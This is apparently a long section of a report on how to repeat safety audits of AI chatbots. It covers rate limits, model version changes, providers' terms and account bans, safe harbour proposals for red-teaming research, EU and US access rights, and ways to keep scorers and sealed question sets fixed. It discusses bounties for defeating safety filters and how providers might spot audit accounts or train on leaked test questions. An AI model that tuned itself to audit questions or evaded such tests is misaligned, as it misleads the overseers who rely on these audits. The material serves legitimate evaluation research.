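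| Round | Requests | 20 a minute, 500 a day | 240 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 questions, 5 repeats | 1,155 | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| 203 questions, 20 repeats | 4,060 | 9 days | 17 minutes |
| Comparison group added, 5 repeats | 4,620 | 10 days | 19 minutes |
| 4,060 conversations of 20 turns | 81,200 | 163 days | 5.6 hours |

Because of the daily cap, the first account needs nine days to finish 4,060 requests that would otherwise take under three and a half hours. Conversations take far longer because each turn is a separate request. The McGill team's simulated users had up to 20 turns, so a large audit of that kind would be impossible on the smaller account.

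An account may reach its token limit before its request limit. If each question and answer together use 1,500 tokens, a cap of 30,000 tokens a minute allows only 20 requests a minute, even if the account's request limit is 240.

Prices also change between rounds, though money is usually a smaller obstacle than time. Google's introductory price for Gemini 4 Carbon ended on 30 November 2026, according to Releasebot, and the standard price is twice as high, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A round of 4,060 calls, each with 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, cost about $45 in November and costs about $89 in December. Google also introduced account spending caps in March 2026, and an auditor who reaches one may have to stop partway through a round.

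### When the system changes during a round

A slow round gives the provider more time to change the system before the auditor finishes. Suppose an auditor with the smaller account had started a nine-day round on Gemini 3.7 Flash on 4 October 2026. Google redirected that name to Gemini 3.8 Flash on the fifth day, so about half of the answers would have come from the new model. If the old model refused 50 per cent of requests and the new one 70 per cent, the round would have shown a refusal rate of about 60 per cent, which is wrong for both models.

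Results may also shift within a short round. In Facchini's September 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage for founders from elite universities was 0.27 standard deviations in the first half and 0.42 in the second. This could be chance, as the difference was not significant after correcting for the 32 checks Facchini ran for changes within rounds. The measured effect was steady in most rounds, with the two halves differing by less than 0.06 standard deviations in 14 of the 16 examined.

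Claude Fable 5.1 sped up partway through its October round, which lasted just over an hour. The first 1,080 calls took 48 minutes, or about 22 a minute, while the next 4,320 took 18 minutes, or 240 a minute. The service evidently handled the later requests differently. Claude's suggested amounts for identical founder profiles also varied more than in September, with a standard deviation of 65,000 euros instead of 38,000, but the faster service may not have contributed to this.

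Sending the questions in random order requires no extra requests and prevents a change partway through the round from affecting only some topics. If an auditor asks all the questions about self-harm first and all those about fraud last, a new filter halfway through will look like a difference between the topics. Facchini ran six business pitches in the same order for every model, which made it impossible to separate the effect of a pitch from the effect of when it ran. Even with random order, the change will affect the overall average. To detect it, the auditor should ask every question once before repeating any, shuffling the order each time, and then compare the early passes with the later ones.

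When an audit covers several models, Facchini recommends alternating between them instead of testing one after another. Each model then gets the same questions at nearly the same time. If all of them start refusing more often on the same afternoon, the auditor's own software is a more likely cause than several providers changing their systems at once. However, the whole round can go only as fast as the slowest account.

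The most useful change is to use fewer repeats and write more questions. Going from 20 repeats to five cuts the number of calls by more than 70 per cent and requires only 28 more questions. Asking each question once would be faster still, but the auditor could not tell a question that the model always refuses from one that it refuses half the time.

Five repeats also make it easier to measure how much a model varies from day to day. The auditor can send all 231 questions once a day for five days, which takes about 12 minutes a day even at 20 requests a minute. Each day's run is a small but complete audit, so if the provider changes the model on the fourth day, the auditor can still compare three full days of answers from the old version with two from the new one.

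A higher usage tier or a research access programme can shorten a round that is still too slow. But the provider may serve tiers differently, so the auditor should use the same one in every round, or test both on the same day before switching. Some cheaper options make timing worse. For example, Google Cloud offers a half-price queue that aims to answer within 24 hours, but it gives the auditor little control over when each question reaches the model.

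## Securing permission to keep testing

Even a well-planned audit schedule fails if the provider closes the auditor's account between rounds. Most auditors start as ordinary customers because it is quick and cheap, and they accept the standard terms of service. Those terms forbid some tests an auditor may want to run and let the provider suspend the account or change the rules before the next round.

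### What the terms forbid

The strictest rules cover the consumer apps, which an auditor studying a consumer law most needs to test. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January for users outside most of Europe, forbid people to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, ban access "through automated or non-human means" unless the user has an API key or the company's explicit permission. An auditor who used a program to put 231 questions to either app five times each would break these rules. Typing all 1,155 prompts by hand would be much less likely to break them, but would take weeks.

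Both companies also forbid users to bypass their safeguards. Asking a chatbot once for help with a fraud and recording whether it refuses hardly counts as doing so. The simulated users in the McGill audit came closer, since they kept pressing for up to 20 turns, but the terms don't specify what counts as bypassing. Anthropic also bans conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, that could include an accurate audit with embarrassing results.

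Testing through the API is easier, since companies sell it for automated use, but its terms can also cause problems for auditors. Google Cloud lets customers run benchmark tests and publish the results on certain conditions. The customer has to run the tests itself, so an auditor can't use a client's account. The publication must include everything a reader needs to replicate the tests, and the customer must let Google benchmark the customer's public products in return. The replication condition helps anyone who wants to repeat the audit, but it conflicts with keeping some questions secret so that the provider can't train a model on them.

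Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* also forbid customers from showing a preview model's output to a third party without Google's written permission. Google exempts a list of models when customers use them through its agent platform, but the list changes. The April 2026 version did not include AlphaGenome 2, and a later one does. An auditor who plans to publish sample answers should save the list that applies on the day of the round.

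### How an account can end between rounds

Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to suspend or end a user's access "at any time without notice to you" unless it has agreed otherwise in a separate agreement, so auditors have a strong reason to negotiate one. OpenAI's listed grounds for suspension include any use that could cause risk or harm to anyone, and an automated monitor might well flag a few hundred questions about poisons on that basis. OpenAI can also close a free account, after a warning, if it has been inactive for more than a year. An auditor who uses a free account for one round a year could lose it if a round runs late.

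API customers get somewhat better treatment. OpenAI's May 2025 business terms let it suspend a customer who broke its policies, without warning where reasonably necessary, but required it to make reasonable efforts to restore access promptly once the customer had resolved the problem. But if the problem is the audit itself, the auditor can resolve it only by stopping. Anthropic's API terms, dated 17 June 2025, exclude any liability for what a customer loses through a suspension, including data, according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

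The terms can also change. OpenAI replaced its May 2025 business terms on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). It promises consumers at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them, and anyone who disagrees must stop using the service. Anthropic emails customers when it updates its commercial terms or usage policy. If the auditor reads the notice when it arrives, 30 days may be enough to run the next round of tests early.

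*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't tell how common the suspensions were or whether the companies had good reasons.

The one case they describe involves Midjourney, an image generator company. After an artist showed that its generator had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem", the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. In its December 2023 terms, Midjourney warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money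 that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

A ban can affect more than the audit. Tech Digest's *Google Restricts Gemini Users Over Terms Violations Linked to Third Party Tools* reports that some users whom Google blocked from its models also lost access to linked services such as Gmail. The report relies on what users said happened to them, but keeping the audit account separate from the team's email account takes little effort.

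Even if the provider allows a new account, it may not restore everything the auditor lost. It can't access models that the provider reserves for existing users, as Google did with Gemini 2.5, and it may start on a usage tier with lower rate limits.

### From social media to AI

Social media researchers had already lost accounts this way. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the New York University researchers behind the Ad Observatory, a project in which volunteers used a browser add-on to record the political advertisements they saw. In January 2022 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published a proposal by Alex Abdo and colleagues for a safe harbour for research on social media platforms. It would protect journalists and researchers from legal liability if they followed set rules, for example on users' privacy. Protection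 would depend on what they did, rather than who they were, and they would have to be able to justify their conduct in court afterwards.

Longpre and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in March 2024 and split it into two voluntary commitments by companies. One of these, the legal safe harbour, addresses the fear of lawsuits that many Twitter researchers had reported. A company would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for disclosing flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under computer access law, not claim that the researcher had circumvented copy protection, and waive any terms of service that restricted the research. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

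None of this would have protected the Ad Observatory's accounts, because a company can suspend a researcher without going to court. Under the technical safe harbour, which addresses such suspensions, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, even when the research went against its interests. It would offer an access programme with independent and timely review of proposals, hear appeals through a transparent process, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended.

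In return, researchers would stay within the agreed systems, leave other people's data alone, avoid disrupting the service and promptly report any flaws they found. They would also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

### What the companies offered, and what has changed

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024:

| Developer | Protection for research on a model's behaviour | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives some reason for a block | Hears appeals |
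|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Academic safety research, with unclear limits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | None beyond security research | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | None beyond security and privacy research | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Permits stress tests if the tester reports harmful output, but makes no legal promise | No | No | No |

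Security research here means looking for flaws such as a way into other people's accounts, not testing whether a chatbot helps with fraud or treats job applicants unfairly. Even for security research, Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI had added its protection for safety research in January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal.

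More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbours. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the case for them to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024). But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by several of the same researchers, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

Anthropic's consumer terms now direct users to instructions for appealing a suspension, which Longpre and colleagues had not found in 2024. HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes where firms pay outsiders for finding flaws, introduced a safe harbour specifically for AI research on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). A firm that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith testing, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if third parties pursue claims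 against them. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the firm owns or controls.

This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but HackerOne's announcement contains no promise about account bans, rate limits or model versions. It doesn't name any firm that had adopted the framework. It lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but a customer can run a bounty programme without adopting the safe harbour. An auditor should therefore look for the commitment in the provider's own policy.

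Bug bounties are a poor substitute for permission to audit. OpenAI invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", and in 2025 Anthropic used HackerOne to pay invited researchers for general methods of defeating Claude's safety filters. These programmes reward researchers for finding a single flaw or bypass, but an auditor has to measure how often ordinary requests succeed, which means recording the many refusals too. The auditor must also repeat the measurement a year later, when the programme may have closed or moved to another model.

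Research access programmes have a similar weakness. They often provide free API credits, but lack of money rarely stops a second round. Longpre and colleagues report that companies often didn't tell unsuccessful applicants they had been rejected, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing an OpenAI employee helped. If auditors have to reapply for each round, the provider can also turn down those whose first results were unwelcome.

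### Telling an auditor from a criminal

A provider can reasonably object that a request for help with fraud looks the same whoever sends it. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to avoid a ban, fraudsters would claim it too.

Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers register in advance by submitting a form with their names, affiliations, API key, timetable and any planned topics that violate the usage policy. When the provider's monitors flagged an account, staff would look for a matching form. If they found none, the company could suspend the account as usual. Otherwise, it would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, whether the requests fitted the stated topics and dates, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. If the company still suspended the account, the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get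 an answer within about 30 days.

This would probably stop most impostors, because a criminal would need an institution to vouch for the work. Stolen credentials would remain a risk, but many thieves would reveal themselves by making requests that don't match the registered topics or dates.

Once an auditor registers, though, the provider knows exactly which requests belong to the audit. It could send those requests to a more cautious model or pay special attention to the auditor's questions. It could also make the system less cautious. Longpre and colleagues discuss exempting researchers from usage moderation, and if a provider did this by switching off its filters for them, the audit would test a system that ordinary users never see. An exemption for an audit should protect the account from penalties but leave every filter in place.

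To check whether the provider treats the registered account differently, a colleague can use an ordinary, unregistered account to ask a random sample of the harmless questions on the same days. If the answers differ noticeably, the provider may be doing so. This check can't cover the dangerous questions, because the colleague would need the same protection to ask them.

### Who decides

The legal safe harbour offers researchers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. HackerOne's guidance for its older safe harbour for security research advises the two sides to consult common best practices when they disagree, but it doesn't provide for anyone to settle the dispute. Security researchers have had decades to develop such practices, while there is much less established practice on questions like how long a simulated user may press a chatbot about suicide.

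Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities, government bodies or nonprofits approve researchers. They suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing and AI models with researchers. Each institution would get its own API keys, authorise its own people and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan set a precedent by acting as the intermediary for access to Meta's user data.

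The arrangement would take the decision away from companies with an interest in the result, but it drops part of the Knight proposal, in which Abdo and colleagues wanted to protect anyone who followed the rules. Under the registration scheme, the company first checks whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, and the artist whom Midjourney suspended might have failed that check. Companies probably won't accept the scheme without some gatekeeping, so it would help to include bodies that can sponsor journalists, artists and small nonprofits.

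### Whether a safe harbour makes audits repeatable

Protection from bans keeps an auditor's account open, but it doesn't keep the old model available. Longpre and colleagues list "continual access to a static model" among the things researchers require, but their proposed commitments don't include it or guarantee a rate limit. Even with full protection from bans, an auditor could find that the provider had retired the version and cut the account to 500 requests a day.

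An appeal can also take longer than the model remains available. If Google had suspended an auditor on the first day of its two-week notice for Gemini 4 Argon, a successful 30-day appeal would have ended 16 days after the model was withdrawn. With Anthropic's usual 60 days' notice, the auditor would have had about a month left. Providers should therefore restore access during an appeal, or at least keep the version available to that auditor until the appeal ends.

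The duty to report flaws promptly can also distort a before-and-after study. Suppose a chatbot helps with 40 of 231 requests in the first round, and the auditor reports all 40. The provider fixes them, a law takes effect, and the second round finds only five failures. Much of the improvement may be due to the auditor's report rather than the law. Researchers can limit this distortion by immediately reporting only the flaws that put people in serious danger, and by withholding a random subset of the requests from the provider until after the final round.

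The provider receives every question, even without a report. Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to train models on conversations flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training. Questions about crime are especially likely to be flagged. The API has another advantage here, because OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 barred the company from using API customers' content to improve its services unless those customers explicitly agreed.

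A safe harbour still removes one common reason studies end early. It also lets researchers choose questions for their importance rather than to avoid annoying the company. Longpre and colleagues say the current uncertainty pushes researchers towards milder tests. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had decided to do this work, so it leaves out those who were deterred.

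### Rights of access in Europe

European law gives some researchers rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill, but none of them was designed for repeating an audit of a chatbot.

| Legal basis | Who qualifies | What they can get | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, public data | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at nonprofits | Data anyone can see on a designated platform | No fixed period |
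| Digital Services Act, non-public data | Researchers at research organisations, after vetting by a national regulator | The data named in an approved request | The period approved |
| AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Access to a general-purpose model, including its source code | As long as the evaluation needs |
| Code of Practice under the AI Act | Outside evaluators whom the provider selects | The most capable version on the market, and one with the fewest safeguards | No minimum period |

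Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to Commission-designated platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Research under the article must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children, or what the platform does about them. A chatbot is covered only if it is part of a designated service or the Commission designates it separately, so an auditor should check the current list of designated services before relying on the article.

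A delegated act setting out the detailed procedure for accessing non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. The regulator has 80 working days, nearly four months, to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. An auditor who wants data for a July round should therefore apply by the previous winter.

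These rights cover data that a platform already holds. A researcher could use them to collect Grok's public replies on X at two dates, or to request records of when X changed its filters, which would have been very useful in January 2026. These rights don't oblige a company to answer new questions or keep a retired model running.

The public-data right has worked poorly so far, as the low acceptance rates at X and TikTok showed. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Regulators are evidently willing to enforce the right, but a fine two years later comes too late for auditors to run the round of tests they missed.

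The AI Act gives its strongest powers to the Commission. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through an API or by other means, fine a provider that refuses, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. An outside auditor can't use Article 92 to demand access, but the Commission could appoint one as an expert.

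The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is more useful to outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, and to publish the criteria for choosing them. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators who follow basic rules on safety, privacy and disclosure. They normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

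That promise combines both halves of the safe harbour and is firmer than most company policies, but its scope is narrow. The Code focuses on very serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so an audit of biased hiring advice would probably fall outside it. Providers also don't have to offer this access for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed. Evaluators get the most capable version on the market, so their access switches to a new version as each one is released, and the version they tested in the first round may be unavailable by the second.

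### Legal risks in the United States

American law gives outside auditors no comparable right to test a commercial model, so they mostly need to know what a company could sue them for. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to obtain information does not break this law merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose. The ruling makes it harder for a company to bring a hacking claim over a breach of its terms of service, but the company can still sue for breach of contract.

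The risk rises after a ban. In Facebook v. Power Ventures, a federal appeals court held in 2016 that continuing to access Facebook after it had expressly withdrawn permission could violate the Act. A suspended auditor should therefore appeal, and get legal advice before opening another account to finish the round.

In 2022 the Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, a policy that CyberScoop describes as a model for HackerOne's AI safe harbour. The policy doesn't bind companies, which can still sue. Companies may also accuse testers of hacking in other disputes. Longpre and colleagues note that when The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's tests of its models amounted to hacking.

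Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. Security researchers have won an exemption, and in June 2023 a petitioner asked for another to cover research on bias in generative AI. Supporters later argued for protecting research on AI trustworthiness more broadly. The Librarian of Congress refused the request in October 2024, on the advice of the Copyright Office.

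The Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that an exemption wouldn't solve the researchers' difficulties, because these came from companies' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201. This conclusion is mildly reassuring about copyright law, but it doesn't establish that any particular test is lawful. It also supports the case for a technical safe harbour, because a provider can close an account without a copyright claim.

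A company's promise cannot protect an auditor from criminal law. Some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to produce even in a test. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidance on such tests and, where appropriate, create safe harbours for them.

### Terms to agree before the first round

An auditor has the most bargaining power before the first results are public, so the agreement should cover every planned round from the start. It should also let the auditor publicly describe the arrangement, because readers can't judge an audit properly without knowing its conditions of access. OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 barred both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission.

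Many providers will refuse to negotiate with a small team. In that case the auditor can buy ordinary API access, test the app by hand, save a dated copy of all the terms in every round, and plan on the assumption that access could end without warning. If the provider is willing to talk, these are the points to settle:

| Subject | What to get in writing |
|---|---|
| Permitted tests | The topics, languages, products and automated methods the auditor may use, with a statement that this permission overrides the standard terms |
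| Duration | Access until at least three months after the last planned round, whatever the earlier results show |
| Versions | The versions the provider will keep available and until when, or enough notice to complete an overlap run |
| Rate limits | A minimum number of requests and tokens per minute and per day, the same in every round |
| Equal treatment | The same models, filters and settings as ordinary customers get, with immediate notice of any exception |
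| Suspension | A named contact, a warning where possible, independent review, and access during an appeal or extra time after it |
| Legal claims | No action for good-faith testing under contract, computer access or copy protection law |
| Reporting | Which flaws the auditor must report at once, and which can wait until after the final round |
| Use of the questions | No training on the auditor's questions or answers, and no tuning of filters to them |
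| Publication | Freedom to publish the results, sample answers and terms of access, with a short fixed limit on any delay for security reasons |
| Staff and accounts | An account in the institution's name, so that a new team member can run the next round |
| Changes | The signed terms stay in force when the provider updates its standard ones |

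## Holding the questions and the scoring fixed

An auditor with secure access can still get a false result if the audit's own tools change between rounds. The scorer is the person, program or model that turns raw answers into results. If it becomes more lenient, the audited system will look safer even when its answers are the same. The risk is greatest when the scorer is a hosted model, because another company decides when it changes.

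### The Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the Perspective API in 2017 as a free service for detecting abusive comments. It gave text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, where toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers soon used it to score the output of language models. They had a model continue a set of prompts, sent the continuations to Perspective, and usually counted anything above 0.5 as toxic.

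Jigsaw retrained the scorer from time to time and warned that it could not announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how this had affected published results. In February 2023 they used Perspective to rescore a widely used collection of about 100,000 prompts that other researchers had scored by September 2020. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Some of the changes were plainly corrections, such as the drop from 0.87 to 0.01 for a harmless sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club. The scorer had probably improved, but its new scores were no longer comparable with the old ones.

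In April 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues turned to HELM, a Stanford benchmark then about six months old that had tested 37 language models. HELM scored each model's text when it added the model, so its ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. They rescored all the stored text at once. The share scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 positions in the ranking changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd as its toxic share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent. A Microsoft model dropped two places although its share stayed the same.

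Jigsaw will run Perspective API until 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. To preserve a basis for comparison, they have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models.

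An auditor who scored a first round with Perspective and still has access should use the remaining weeks to rescore those answers with both Perspective and its replacement. From January, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to do this. The auditor should also choose the replacement carefully. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's free moderation service has the same weakness, because its only model name, omni-moderation-latest, is an alias.

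### Language models as scorers

Many auditors now use a general language model as the scorer, as the McGill team did. Newer versions of these models are not always stricter, so an auditor cannot apply the same correction to all of them. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of the same models score a fixed set of research proposals. Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 standard deviations on a small test set and 0.73 on a larger one. Mistral's new version gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, but its written comments remained specific to each proposal, so an auditor who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem.

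Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new scorer on a fixed sample first, which takes about 200 calls. The right response depends on what has changed:

| Change in the scorer | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The scale has shifted | Scores rise or fall, but the answers stay in much the same order | Convert old scores to the new scale |
| The order has changed | Answers swap places more often than when one version scores them twice | Rescore everything with one version, or keep the old scorer |
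| The scores have bunched together | More than half the answers get the same score | Do not use the new scorer |

The thresholds were set partly after the data had been seen, and research proposals are very different from answers about fraud or self-harm. An auditor should therefore run the test on answers from the audit itself.

Changing the scorer's instructions can matter as much as changing the model. In an extreme example from *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 workshop paper, the average score for the same eight stored outputs was 0, 8 and 10 out of 10 under three versions of the judge. Smaller changes may not show in the average. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 choose the better of two fixed answers to each of 500 prompts. When the instructions put more weight on accuracy, the share of prompts with a changed outcome was 6.7 percentage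 points higher than when Yorke repeated the same set-up, but the overall score barely moved. As in the McGill audit, a steady overall score can hide changes within individual categories of harm.

### What to freeze and what to store

The auditor should store the exact text of every request, including the system prompt, settings and any attached files, along with its hash. Comparing the hashes before each round shows whether anything has changed, since even very small changes in wording can matter. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models to endorse one of two reasonable options, such as a name for a cat. Ending the question with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised agreement by about 25 percentage points on average.

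An audit with simulated users needs to keep the user's behavior the same, as well as the opening message. If a hosted model plays the user, a new version of that model may press harder or give up sooner, which changes the test. To avoid this, the auditor can run the simulated user on an open-weight model or replay the user's side of stored conversations. Replayed messages may stop making sense once the chatbot's replies differ from the stored ones, so replay works best for short exchanges.

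Keeping every raw answer also makes rescoring possible. Pozzobon and colleagues could rescore HELM only because its developers had published the models' answers. The scorer's raw output is worth keeping for the same reason. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of models debated which of two answers was better, and this raised accuracy by as much as 32 percentage points. But the software counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. The researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate because they had stored neither the raw text nor a record of which verdicts were unreadable.

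To check the scorer, the auditor needs a reference sample of stored answers that people have scored by hand. These answers never change, so if the scorer's results on them shift by more than its usual variation, the scorer has changed. The sample has to be large enough to reveal a modest shift. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated continuous monitoring in which the scorer switched from one Gemini model to another that was slightly more lenient. With 200 reference items, checked at every fifth step, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items, checked at every twentieth step, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. An auditor who works in rounds can rescore the whole reference sample each time.

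After the last round, one scorer should rescore the answers from all rounds in random order, with no round labels. Ideally the scorer is an open-weight model on the auditor's own machine, so that no company can change or retire it. The auditor should keep the scorer's weights, serving software and instructions and, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends, record its numerical precision and batch size.

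### An invented example

An auditor collects 200 answers before a law and 200 after it. The scorer used in the first round has since been retired, and its successor has a stricter standard for harm, flagging an answer only if the instructions are complete enough to follow.

| Invented results | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, 200 answers | 60 harmful | 40 harmful |
| Round 2, 200 answers | Not available | 40 harmful |

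In the original scores, harmful answers fall from 30 to 20 per cent, more than chance would usually produce. When the auditor rescores the first round with the new scorer, the rate is 20 per cent in both rounds, so there is no fall.

Rescoring makes the rounds comparable, but it doesn't make the scorer accurate. Suppose that people had marked 75 answers in the reference sample as harmful, and that the old scorer flagged all 75 but the new one only 50. Neither flagged any harmless answers. The general relationship is

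m = s·h + f·(1 − h)

Here m is the measured share of harmful answers and h is the true share. The scorer catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If s = 2/3 and f = 0, a measured share of 20 per cent in both rounds means about 30 per cent of the answers in each round were harmful.

If s and f stay the same, the measured change between rounds is (s − f) times the true change. With the new scorer, a real fall of 15 points would therefore show up as only 10. But s may change even if the scorer is frozen. If the newer chatbot gives harmful advice in vaguer language, the scorer may miss more of it, and the chatbot will look safer than it is. People should therefore hand-score a sample from every round, again without knowing which round each answer came from.

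### Published and sealed questions

Publishing the questions lets other people repeat the audit and check whether the questions were fair. But published questions can enter the training data of later models, or a provider can tune its system to them. Either could raise audit scores without improving the answers users get, and an auditor could easily credit the higher scores to a new law.

Published tests end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) prompted four public base models with a few test questions and let them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming test, and their reference solutions. It had the highest average score of the four models over 20 tests, but the lowest after the researchers gave no credit for the questions it had reproduced. This correction is harsh, since the model might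 have solved some of those questions anyway. DeepSeek's model reproduced only 9 per cent of HumanEval, so the problem varies widely between developers. These were tests of ability, and questions about harmful requests may leak less often or have a different effect when they do.

An ordinary API test sends the questions to the provider, even if they are sealed and unpublished. *M-GATE* (2026), a private test of grammar and translation, calls for terms that forbid the provider from storing its questions or training on them, where such terms are available. The auditor has to trust the provider to follow those terms, and outsiders can't rerun the exact test.

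*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical alternative in which the auditor's questions and the provider's model both go into a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts its memory and produces signed proof of the software it is running. Neither side can see what the other put in. In a pilot, the researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety prompts from the nonprofit MLCommons. The method needs the provider's cooperation, and it tests the model's weights and the code that runs them, not the live service with all its filters. Only overall results leave the enclave, so an auditor would have no raw answers to rescore later.

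A reasonable compromise is to write one large pool of questions and divide it at random before the first round:

| Set | When to ask it | Who can read it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Every round | Everyone | Lets others repeat part of the audit |
| Sealed | Every round | The auditor, and the provider once the auditor has sent it | Measures change on the same unpublished questions |
| Reserve | A new part in each later round | Nobody outside the audit until its round | Tests whether results hold on questions the provider has never received |

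*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, is structured similarly, with 498 public questions, a sealed set for its leaderboard, and 672 in reserve in case the sealed set leaks. *MedPhysBench* (2026) generates its 1,200 test questions from a secret key, so a new key produces a fresh but equivalent set. It has also published a hash that commits its developers to the sealed questions. An auditor can publish such a hash before the first round and reveal the questions after the last one, so that anyone can confirm the questions never changed. Adding a long random string to the questions before computing the hash stops outsiders from testing guesses against the hash.

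If a system does much better on public questions than on sealed ones, it may have learned the public ones. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety test, checked this by building two systems that were deliberately taught its public cases. Both were nearly perfect on those cases and clearly worse on the private ones. A small gap is harder to interpret because the sets may differ in difficulty. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions than on the sealed ones, the opposite of what leakage would produce.

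An auditor with two rounds of results can look at how the gap between the public and sealed questions changes. In an invented example, refusals rise from 60 to 85 per cent on the public questions and from 62 to 70 per cent on the sealed ones. The rise is 17 points larger on the public questions, which suggests that the system has become familiar with them. The 8-point rise on the sealed questions is the better estimate of the general change in behaviour. If refusals on the new reserve questions are well below 70 per cent, even 8 points may be too high, because the provider received the sealed questions in the first round.

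### Cheap batteries and drift-audit files

Repeating a fixed test can cost very little. Parikh's batteries are short, frozen sets of public questions given to models from many companies, and anyone can rerun them when a new model comes out. At list prices in September 2026, the batteries that used an API cost a median of three cents per model. Tests of coding agents, which work through a small software project, cost about $2 per set-up.

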